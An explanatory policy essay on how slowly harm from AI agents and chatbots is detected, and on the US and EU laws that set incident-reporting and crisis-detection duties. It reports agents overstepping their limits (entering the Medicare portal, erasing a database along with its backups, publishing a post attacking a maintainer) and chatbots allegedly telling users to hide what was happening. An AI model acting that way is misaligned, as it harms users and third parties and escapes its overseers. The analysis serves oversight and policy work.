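Agents can also misbehave in public. In February 2026 an agent published a post attacking a volunteer who maintained an open-source software project. Anyone, including the target, could read it as soon as it was online, without access to the agent's logs. People can recognise such an attack as soon as they come across it, which probably takes hours or days. By contrast, Services Australia learned about the access to its portal after 84 days, and only because OpenAI told it.

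Readers of a public post can see what the agent wrote but not necessarily who runs the agent or what instructions it received. If the operator is anonymous, the target may not know whom to ask for a correction, so detection can still be delayed after many people have read the post. Hugging Face had the same problem in July.

Making posts public also helps people catch only the harms that appear in them. Readers would have no reason to suspect an agent that writes polite public messages while deleting files on its operator's computer.

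### What studies of agent sessions measure

A developer can study agent sessions in aggregate, as it does chats. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model classified each transcript by the kind of work involved, how much the user seemed to know about the task, who made the decisions and whether the session succeeded.

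Users made about 70 per cent of the decisions about what to do, but only 20 per cent of those about how to do it. Claude took about ten actions per instruction on average, and sometimes more than 100. A user who checks only the final result could easily miss a harmful step.

The study's strictest measure of success required solid evidence, such as passing tests or explicit confirmation from the user. Fifteen per cent of sessions by apparent novices met this standard, compared with 28 to 33 per cent for users with at least intermediate knowledge. It measured whether users got what they asked for, but an agent can do that and still cause damage elsewhere. If Claude repaired a program so that it passed every test but also deleted an unrelated folder, the session could count as a success unless the transcript showed the deletion.

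The researchers looked for signs of failure, including errors, repeated attempts and frustrated users. When sessions ran into trouble, novices gave up without producing any code 19 per cent of the time, compared with 5 to 7 per cent for everyone else. People who give up may not complain, so a developer that relies on feedback could hear too little from its least experienced customers.

Two omissions matter most for detecting harm. The researchers could not observe what happened after a session, such as whether anyone used the code or whether it later failed. They also excluded sessions that ran without a person taking part, which they describe as a substantial share of activity. Misbehaviour could go unnoticed longest in these sessions. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* quotes a user who said that a drop in quality is obvious in interactive work but stays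 "silent until 3 tasks downstream" in automated work.

The study period also overlaps with the faults of March and April, but success rates in sessions that produced code still rose over the seven months. Better models may have outweighed the faults, or the faults may have affected too few sessions to change the trend. A rising seven-month average would not have alerted Anthropic to a problem that lasted a few weeks. To catch such a problem, a developer would need to compare results by day and by product version.

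Outside researchers have even less data. Anthropic's research-access pilot covered only consumers' Claude Code sessions, so it could not have shown what agents were doing inside companies.

### Logs, feedback commands and contract clauses

Customers can shorten the delay by keeping their own records. During the complaints about Claude Code, Stella Laurenzo published an analysis of 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls (actions such as opening or editing a file). She found that Claude had shifted from studying code before changing it towards editing it straight away. InfoQ notes that Anthropic's explanation does not confirm all her claims, but the symptoms closely match the three causes. Kennedy's firm tracked defects, security problems and completed tasks, and measured a 47 per cent drop in code quality.

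Such records let a developer investigate what would otherwise be a vague impression. Laurenzo, for example, could not have shown that anything had changed without the earlier sessions. If an agent has its own account, the records also help a customer tell its mistakes from an employee's.

However, few customers have the time or skill for an analysis like hers, and customers cannot see changes on the developer's side. The log also has to be stored where the agent cannot alter it. PocketOS lost its backups because the agent could erase them along with the database, and a log on the same volume would presumably have been erased too.

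Feedback commands are easier to use. Claude Code has one called /feedback, and Anthropic says it was ultimately able to find and fix the faults because people used the command or posted reproducible examples online. A built-in command can also send a complaint directly to the developer, bypassing a support desk that might treat it as a misunderstanding. If the customer agrees to attach the session, engineers can examine a conversation that a contract would otherwise prevent them from seeing.

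User reporting depends on someone noticing the fault, and an automated job may have nobody watching. Customers may also be unable to attach a session that contains trade secrets or their own clients' data. Even with many people complaining, Anthropic took weeks to explain what was wrong. A feedback command delivers reports sooner but does not help engineers much if the reports describe three different faults at once.

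A contract could require the customer to tell the developer about serious damage within, say, 72 hours, and the developer to warn customers about faults that might affect them. It could also name a contact on each side, which would avoid a repeat of the unread email to Services Australia.

The deadline should run from the first credible sign of an incident. If it starts only once the developer has confirmed the facts, the developer can investigate for a month without breaking the contract. Early notices will sometimes be wrong, so the clause should also require updates. A clause that makes customers pay for damage they report could discourage them from reporting it.

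Delays can also add up when several companies supply one agent. If PocketOS had 72 hours to tell Cursor, and Cursor had another 72 to tell Anthropic, which made the model, six days could pass before Anthropic heard anything, even if both companies met their deadlines. A customer could shorten the delay by notifying all its suppliers at once, but it may not know who they are.

Contracts also protect only the companies that sign them. Services Australia had not bought or deployed the agent that entered the Medicare portal, so an incident clause in a customer's contract would not have required OpenAI to notify the agency.

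## Laws that shorten the delay

Unlike a contract, which binds only the companies that sign it, a law can require a developer to report harm suffered by people who never dealt with it. California, New York and the European Union have passed such laws since 2024. Some require software to look for a crisis during a conversation. Others set a deadline for reporting to a regulator, or give outsiders a way to obtain information later. Several of the strictest duties do not start until 2027.

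### Detecting a crisis in the chat

New York's AI companion law took effect on November 5, 2025, according to *Letter Notifies AI Companions About New Safeguards*, from Governor Hochul's office. The law requires any AI companion offered in the state to have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and self-harm and for referring the user to a crisis service. It does not require the company to tell anyone other than the user what it detects. The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 for each day of a violation, according to the text in AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C* (2025).

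The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) took effect in January 2026 and imposes a similar duty. It also requires the operator of a companion chatbot to publish details of its crisis protocol. Someone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

These laws define their scope differently, so they may not all cover a general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT. New York's AI companion law covers systems that remember earlier sessions, ask unprompted questions about emotions and keep up a dialogue on personal matters. It exempts products that companies design and market mainly for efficiency, research or technical help, so an assistant could fall outside it. California's broader definition probably covers ChatGPT. It includes any chatbot that gives human-like replies and can meet a user's social needs, and it exempts a work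 tool only if people use it for nothing else.

A second New York law, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on October 28, 2026, covers almost any chatbot that adapts its replies to the user. The Legal 500's *New York Enacts AI Chatbot Safeguards For Minors* (2026) lists the features the law bans for under-18s, including flattery and encouraging a child to keep conversations secret or avoid seeking help. The ban on encouraging secrecy could make harm easier to discover, since the chatbots in the Raine and Wan cases allegedly told users to hide what was happening. Penalties can reach $25,000 per violation, and the attorney general must run a complaints website, according to El Cronista's *NY bans AI chatbots from pretending to be human with kids* (2026). The Legal 500 and El Cronista say the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) gives June 1.

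One of the bans may hinder detection. It prohibits a chatbot from using what a minor said about their health or personal life more than 12 hours earlier or in a previous session. OpenAI's safety summaries do something very similar when they carry warning signs from one chat to the next. California had avoided this problem in a law signed that September, whose limits on chatbot memory don't apply to information an operator needs to keep a child safe.

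Other proposals would bring a person into the conversation. Under draft Chinese rules on human-like AI services from December 2025, an employee would have to take over if a user explicitly talked about suicide, and get in touch with a guardian or emergency contact. Under a 2026 bill described in an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, if a user expressed a credible intention to harm themselves or others twice within 72 hours, the chatbot would have to stop replying until a human moderator had reviewed the case. The moderator could see a bad reply from the chatbot as well as the user's distress, but a person in crisis might wait a long time with no answer.

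### Telling a parent and keeping the evidence

California passed a stricter law for children in 2026, SB 1119, called Adam's Law after Adam Raine. His mother spoke at the signing on September 10. OpenAI, which the Raines are suing, publicly supported the bill, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026).

Most duties under SB 1119 begin on July 1, 2027 (text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119*, 2026). If an operator determines that there is a "credible and imminent threat" of suicide or self-harm by a child, it must do at least one of two things. It can notify a parent as soon as practicable, provided the parent's and child's accounts are linked and the notice does not put the child at risk of serious harm. Or it can connect the child directly to a crisis helpline, which allows it to comply without telling a parent.

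The stricter version before the Assembly in the summer would have required an operator to notify the parent of a linked account within 12 hours if the child was at substantial risk of harm, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 1119* (2026). The final text gives no number of hours.

Adam's Law may help families who cannot find the chats. An operator that has sent a parent a crisis notice must keep the relevant conversations for at least three years in an exportable form. The same duty applies if it knows of a child's death or serious self-harm "based on" the child's conversations with the chatbot. It is unclear whether this means that the conversations caused the harm or that the company learned of the harm from them. On the second reading, the duty would rarely cover a death, because the conversations end before the user dies. Even on the first,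 a company seldom learns of a death unless a relative contacts it.

SB 1119 also deletes the specific protections for minors in SB 243, such as a reminder every three hours to take a break. According to National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* (2026), the new law takes effect on January 1, 2027, six months before most of its requirements start to apply. So California may have neither set of protections in the first half of 2027, although the general duty to maintain a crisis protocol continues.

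### Telling a regulator

Laws on the most powerful models require companies to report individual incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to *frontier developers*, companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The limit falls to 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

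From January 1, 2027, New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, instead of 15 days. According to the text on the New York State Senate's website, the 72 hours begin when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to have a "reasonable belief" that one has. A developer could not wait until it understood everything before reporting, as OpenAI did with the Medicare breach. It can amend the report later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must also notify the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

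New York is preparing to enforce the RAISE Act. It opened a portal on November 10 where the largest developers must register by January 1, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit a week later.

Both states' laws are aimed mainly at disasters. They define a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the New York definition, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* confirms that California uses the same one. Some smaller events also count as critical safety incidents. California's list includes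 loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), and a model that deliberately evades its developer's safeguards. A chatbot that encourages one user's delusion would probably not qualify, because no one has lost control of it.

The EU's AI Act defines a *serious incident* more broadly. One death, or serious harm to one person's health, is enough if an AI system led to it directly or indirectly. Providers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, must tell a national authority within 15 days of becoming aware of such an incident, or within 10 days if someone died and 2 days if the incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. However, the 2026 Digital Omnibus, an amending law, postponed the high-risk rules to December 2, 2027 for most stand-alone systems and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products.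 Even then, the rules will not usually cover general-purpose chatbots.

Separately, the AI Act has since August 2025 required providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice sets a deadline of 10 days for reporting a death and 15 days for reporting serious harm to someone's health, counting from when the company learns that its model was involved. Of the incident-reporting duties described here, this one best fits a death after private conversations with ChatGPT.

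The table shows the state of the law in early December 2026. It includes Adam's Law, although notice under that law goes to a family rather than a regulator.

| Law | What starts the clock | Deadline and recipient | Maximum penalty | In force? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York companion law | Signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm | Referral to the user on detection; no report | $15,000 a day | Yes |
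| California SB 243 | The calendar | Yearly count to the Office of Suicide Prevention | $1,000 per violation, or actual damages if greater | Protocol yes; reports from July 1, 2027 |
| California SB 1119 (Adam's Law) | The operator determines that a threat to a child is credible and imminent | Parent "as soon as practicable", or a helpline connection for the child | $15,000 per affected child | No; duty begins July 1, 2027 |
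| California SB 53 | Discovery of a critical safety incident | 15 days to the Office of Emergency Services; 24 hours to an authority if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation | Yes |
| New York RAISE Act | Determination or reasonable belief | 72 hours to the state; 24 hours to an authority if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million, then $3 million | No; January 1, 2027 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Awareness of a serious incident | 2, 10 or 15 days to a national authority | Set by each country | High-risk rules postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
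| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | Awareness that the model was involved | "Without undue delay" to the AI Office | €15 million or 3% of global turnover, whichever is greater | Yes |

None of the American laws in the table generally requires a developer to tell the police about a user who talks about attacking someone. OpenAI's referrals since Tumbler Ridge follow its own criteria.

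### What reaches the public and researchers

From July 1, 2027, SB 243 requires operators of companion chatbots to report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services in the previous calendar year. They must also describe their protocols for handling suicidal thoughts. The Office of Suicide Prevention must post data from the reports online.

The count of crisis referrals will be hard to interpret. A company that made 100,000 referrals may have identified nearly every user in danger or only a tenth of them, and the number does not show what the chatbot wrote next. OpenAI says ChatGPT directed Adam Raine to seek help more than 100 times. If each had been a crisis referral, he alone would have added more than 100 to the total, but the replies his parents are suing over would not have appeared in the report. The law also restricts the report to the items it lists, so an operator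 cannot include its number of users, which readers would need to find elsewhere to calculate a rate.

An earlier draft of the law would have been more useful. According to an analysis published by the California Legislature, it would have required operators to count how often they detected suicidal thoughts and how often the chatbot itself brought up the subject. The second count would have measured the chatbot's behaviour directly. The draft also required regular outside audits, which the final law omits.

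Californians will not normally see individual incident reports filed under SB 53, because the bill text from the California Legislature exempts them from the state's Public Records Act. The state can share them with lawmakers and the federal government. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary of incidents, combined and anonymized. New York's new oversight office will also publish annual reports, according to *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety* from Governor Hochul's office. Keeping incident reports confidential can stop other people from exploiting a weakness, but users with the same problem will not learn from those reports that it has happened to anyone else.

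Adam's Law restores audits for chatbots that children can use. By January 1, 2029, and every two years after that, an outside auditor must check whether the operator complies. The operator then has 90 days to publish a high-level summary. The attorney general also receives a summary and can obtain the full report for cause, but must keep it confidential.

Outside researchers lost the most between the July version and the final law. The July version would have required the attorney general to set up a process for them to study anonymised audit data. It would also have let people who reported an incident to an operator read other people's reports, which might have shown a parent that several families had the same problem. The final law contains neither provision.

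### Compelling answers after the event

Regulators can also demand information from a company before they have proof of a violation. Castanet's *California governor signs law to protect kids from the risks of AI* reports that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) opened an inquiry in September 2025 into the risks to children who use chatbots as companions. It sent orders to seven companies: Alphabet, Character Technologies (the company behind Character.AI), Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the agency use such orders to study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law.

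The orders asked, among other things, how the companies test for harm before release and monitor for it afterwards. Good answers could reveal when each company first noticed a problem, usually the hardest date for outsiders to establish. But the FTC decides whether to publish any findings, and it appears to have published none by early December 2026. Its study of social media and video companies took almost four years, from orders in December 2020 to a staff report in September 2024.

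In October 2025, Australia's online-safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, used a similar power to require four companion-app companies, including Chai Research, to explain how they protect children. In Britain, Ofcom can also demand information, but only from services that the Online Safety Act covers. The act largely excludes private conversations with an assistant unless the product also lets users share content with each other or searches the web.

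Investigators need to know whom to ask before they can use such powers. The Italian authority acted against Replika only after journalists and reviewers had described the problem, and the FTC's inquiry followed the first lawsuits over teenagers' deaths. Such orders are therefore more useful for learning how long a company knew about a harm than for finding one that nobody has noticed.

### A teenager in crisis

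An invented case shows how the laws would work together. A 16-year-old tells a general-purpose assistant in a private chat that he is thinking of suicide. The assistant often suggests a helpline but sometimes gives him dangerous advice. His account is not linked to a parent's. Two weeks later he attempts suicide and is taken to hospital. His parents do not know about the chats.

The table assumes that every law is fully in force and that he lives in the place it covers.

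| Law | Who would have to report, and when | What the public would learn |
|---|---|---|
| New York companion law | Nobody; the assistant refers him to a crisis service if the law covers it | Nothing |
| New York law on minors | Nobody; the attorney general can act on a complaint | Nothing, unless the state sues |
| SB 243 | The operator adds his referrals to a yearly count | A total, roughly 6 to 18 months later |
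| Adam's Law | Nobody outside the company at first; a helpline connection is enough | Nothing about him |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Almost certainly nobody | Nothing |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | Possibly the developer, to the AI Office, within 15 days of learning that its model was involved | Nothing automatically |

Under Adam's Law, a linked account would change the outcome only if the company noticed the danger and chose to notify the parent instead of offering the helpline connection. If the company later learned of the suicide attempt, it would have to preserve the chats and, where practicable, notify a parent. Without a linked account, it may not have a parent's address.

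If he died, the company would still have no incident to report under the most natural reading of SB 53 or the RAISE Act. The European code would give it ten days to report, starting when it learned that its model was involved. It would most likely learn this from his parents after they had opened his phone, so the family would already know what the report was meant to reveal.

The best chance of earlier detection comes from a less prominent part of Adam's Law, which requires operators that admit children to give third parties a way to report child-safety incidents directly to them. The attorney general must also set up a complaint channel by January 1, 2028. A school counsellor who had seen a child's chats could then report the assistant without hiring a lawyer or finding a journalist. Allan Brooks wrote to OpenAI repeatedly without reaching its safety staff, so it matters who reads these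 reports. The law doesn't set a deadline for reading or answering them.

### A clock that starts when the company knows

The deadlines for reporting incidents all start when a company knows, or has good reason to believe, that one has occurred, so none of them limits how long the company can take to find out.

In the Medicare breach, OpenAI took 54 days to discover its agent's access to the portal and notified the Australian agency on day 84. The incident might not have met the definition in either California's or New York's law, and both laws require a report to the state, not to the victim. But if a 72-hour rule had required notice to the agency, OpenAI would have had to notify it by day 57. A 15-day rule would have given OpenAI until day 69. Even the shorter deadline would have removed only 27 of the 84 days.

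The earlier model gives a similar result for chats. In its private example, the first user report arrives after 50 days on average. If someone able to act reads it at once, the regulator hears by day 65 under a 15-day rule and by day 53 under a 72-hour rule. Doubling the share of harmed users who report would bring that first report 25 days sooner, about twice the gain from switching to the shorter deadline.

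Deadlines that start when a company learns of an incident can also discourage it from looking. A company that searches its chats for harmful replies may find incidents it then has to report, which it could have avoided by not searching. New York's "reasonable belief" standard reduces this problem because a developer cannot ignore facts it already has, but it does not require the developer to look for more.

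The companion laws require software to detect when a user is in crisis, but not when a chatbot is making the crisis worse. They also do not require operators to report individual cases to a regulator. The frontier laws require such reports, but do not require anyone to search private chats for the harms families have sued over. A law that combined detection and reporting might, for example, require an operator to check a random sample of its chatbot's replies to users in crisis every month and report the share that failed.

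### Objections and replies

Any duty to detect a crisis requires software to examine private conversations. People who oppose this on privacy grounds can point out that a teenager may be hiding from the parent who would receive the alert. Adam's Law rules out a notice that would put the child at risk of serious harm, but the company has to judge that risk from the chat alone and may know nothing about the parent.

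Alerts could also stop teenagers from seeking help. Adam's Law requires operators to tell children with linked accounts, in language they can understand, that a parent may learn of a risk to their safety. This is fair to the child, but some will respond by saying less or refusing to link their accounts. The helpline option is less likely to deter them, though it works only if the child uses it.

False alarms are a stronger objection to automatic notices than to referrals. OpenAI estimated that 0.15 per cent of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning. At that rate, if a classifier had 99 per cent recall and 99 per cent specificity, only about 13 per cent of the users it flagged would be real cases. Showing the rest a helpline number does little harm, but messaging their parents can do a lot, and staff would have to review a great many chats to avoid it.

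Over-reporting can be a problem for regulators too. If a company had to report every suspected bad reply within 72 hours, a serious case could sit unread among thousands of trivial ones. The frontier laws avoid this by covering few events. A middle course would be to require prompt reports of deaths and serious injuries, including suspected ones, and periodic totals for everything else. The European rules come closest to the first requirement.

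Companies have complained most about cost and vague wording. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce considered SB 1119 too prescriptive and burdensome, and the American Innovators Network expected disproportionate costs for startups. The final law exempts operators with less than $500 million in yearly revenue from the audits until 2032. SB 53 and the RAISE Act impose their heaviest duties only on developers above the same revenue threshold.

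Revenue is a poor guide to risk, however. Chai was a small company with five million users when Pierre died, and a revenue threshold like this would probably have exempted it. SB 243's duties are cheaper to meet and apply to operators of every size, which makes more sense for companion apps. A regulator could also make audits cheaper for small firms by supplying standard tests.

The industry group Tech:NYC criticised the "vague language" of New York's chatbot law for minors, according to Khaleej Times' *New York passes law restricting minors' use of AI chatbots* (2026). Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum also said, in Boston 25 News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, that several of the banned categories are broad or undefined, so it is unclear where ordinary responsiveness ends. Vague terms also make violations harder to detect, because two reviewers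 who disagree about what counts as flattery will report different numbers of violations from the same chats.

Reporting only counts addresses much of the privacy objection. SB 243 bars identifiers and personal data from its reports, which could have included the number of failed replies and total users without naming anyone. But a company still has to examine chats to produce the counts, and the company that looks hardest may appear to have the most dangerous product. SB 243 requires "evidence-based methods" for measuring suicidal thoughts but lets each operator choose its method. Unless the state specifies a common one, a parent comparing two chatbots in 2027 will not be able to tell whether the one with more referrals has more users in crisis or better software for finding them.
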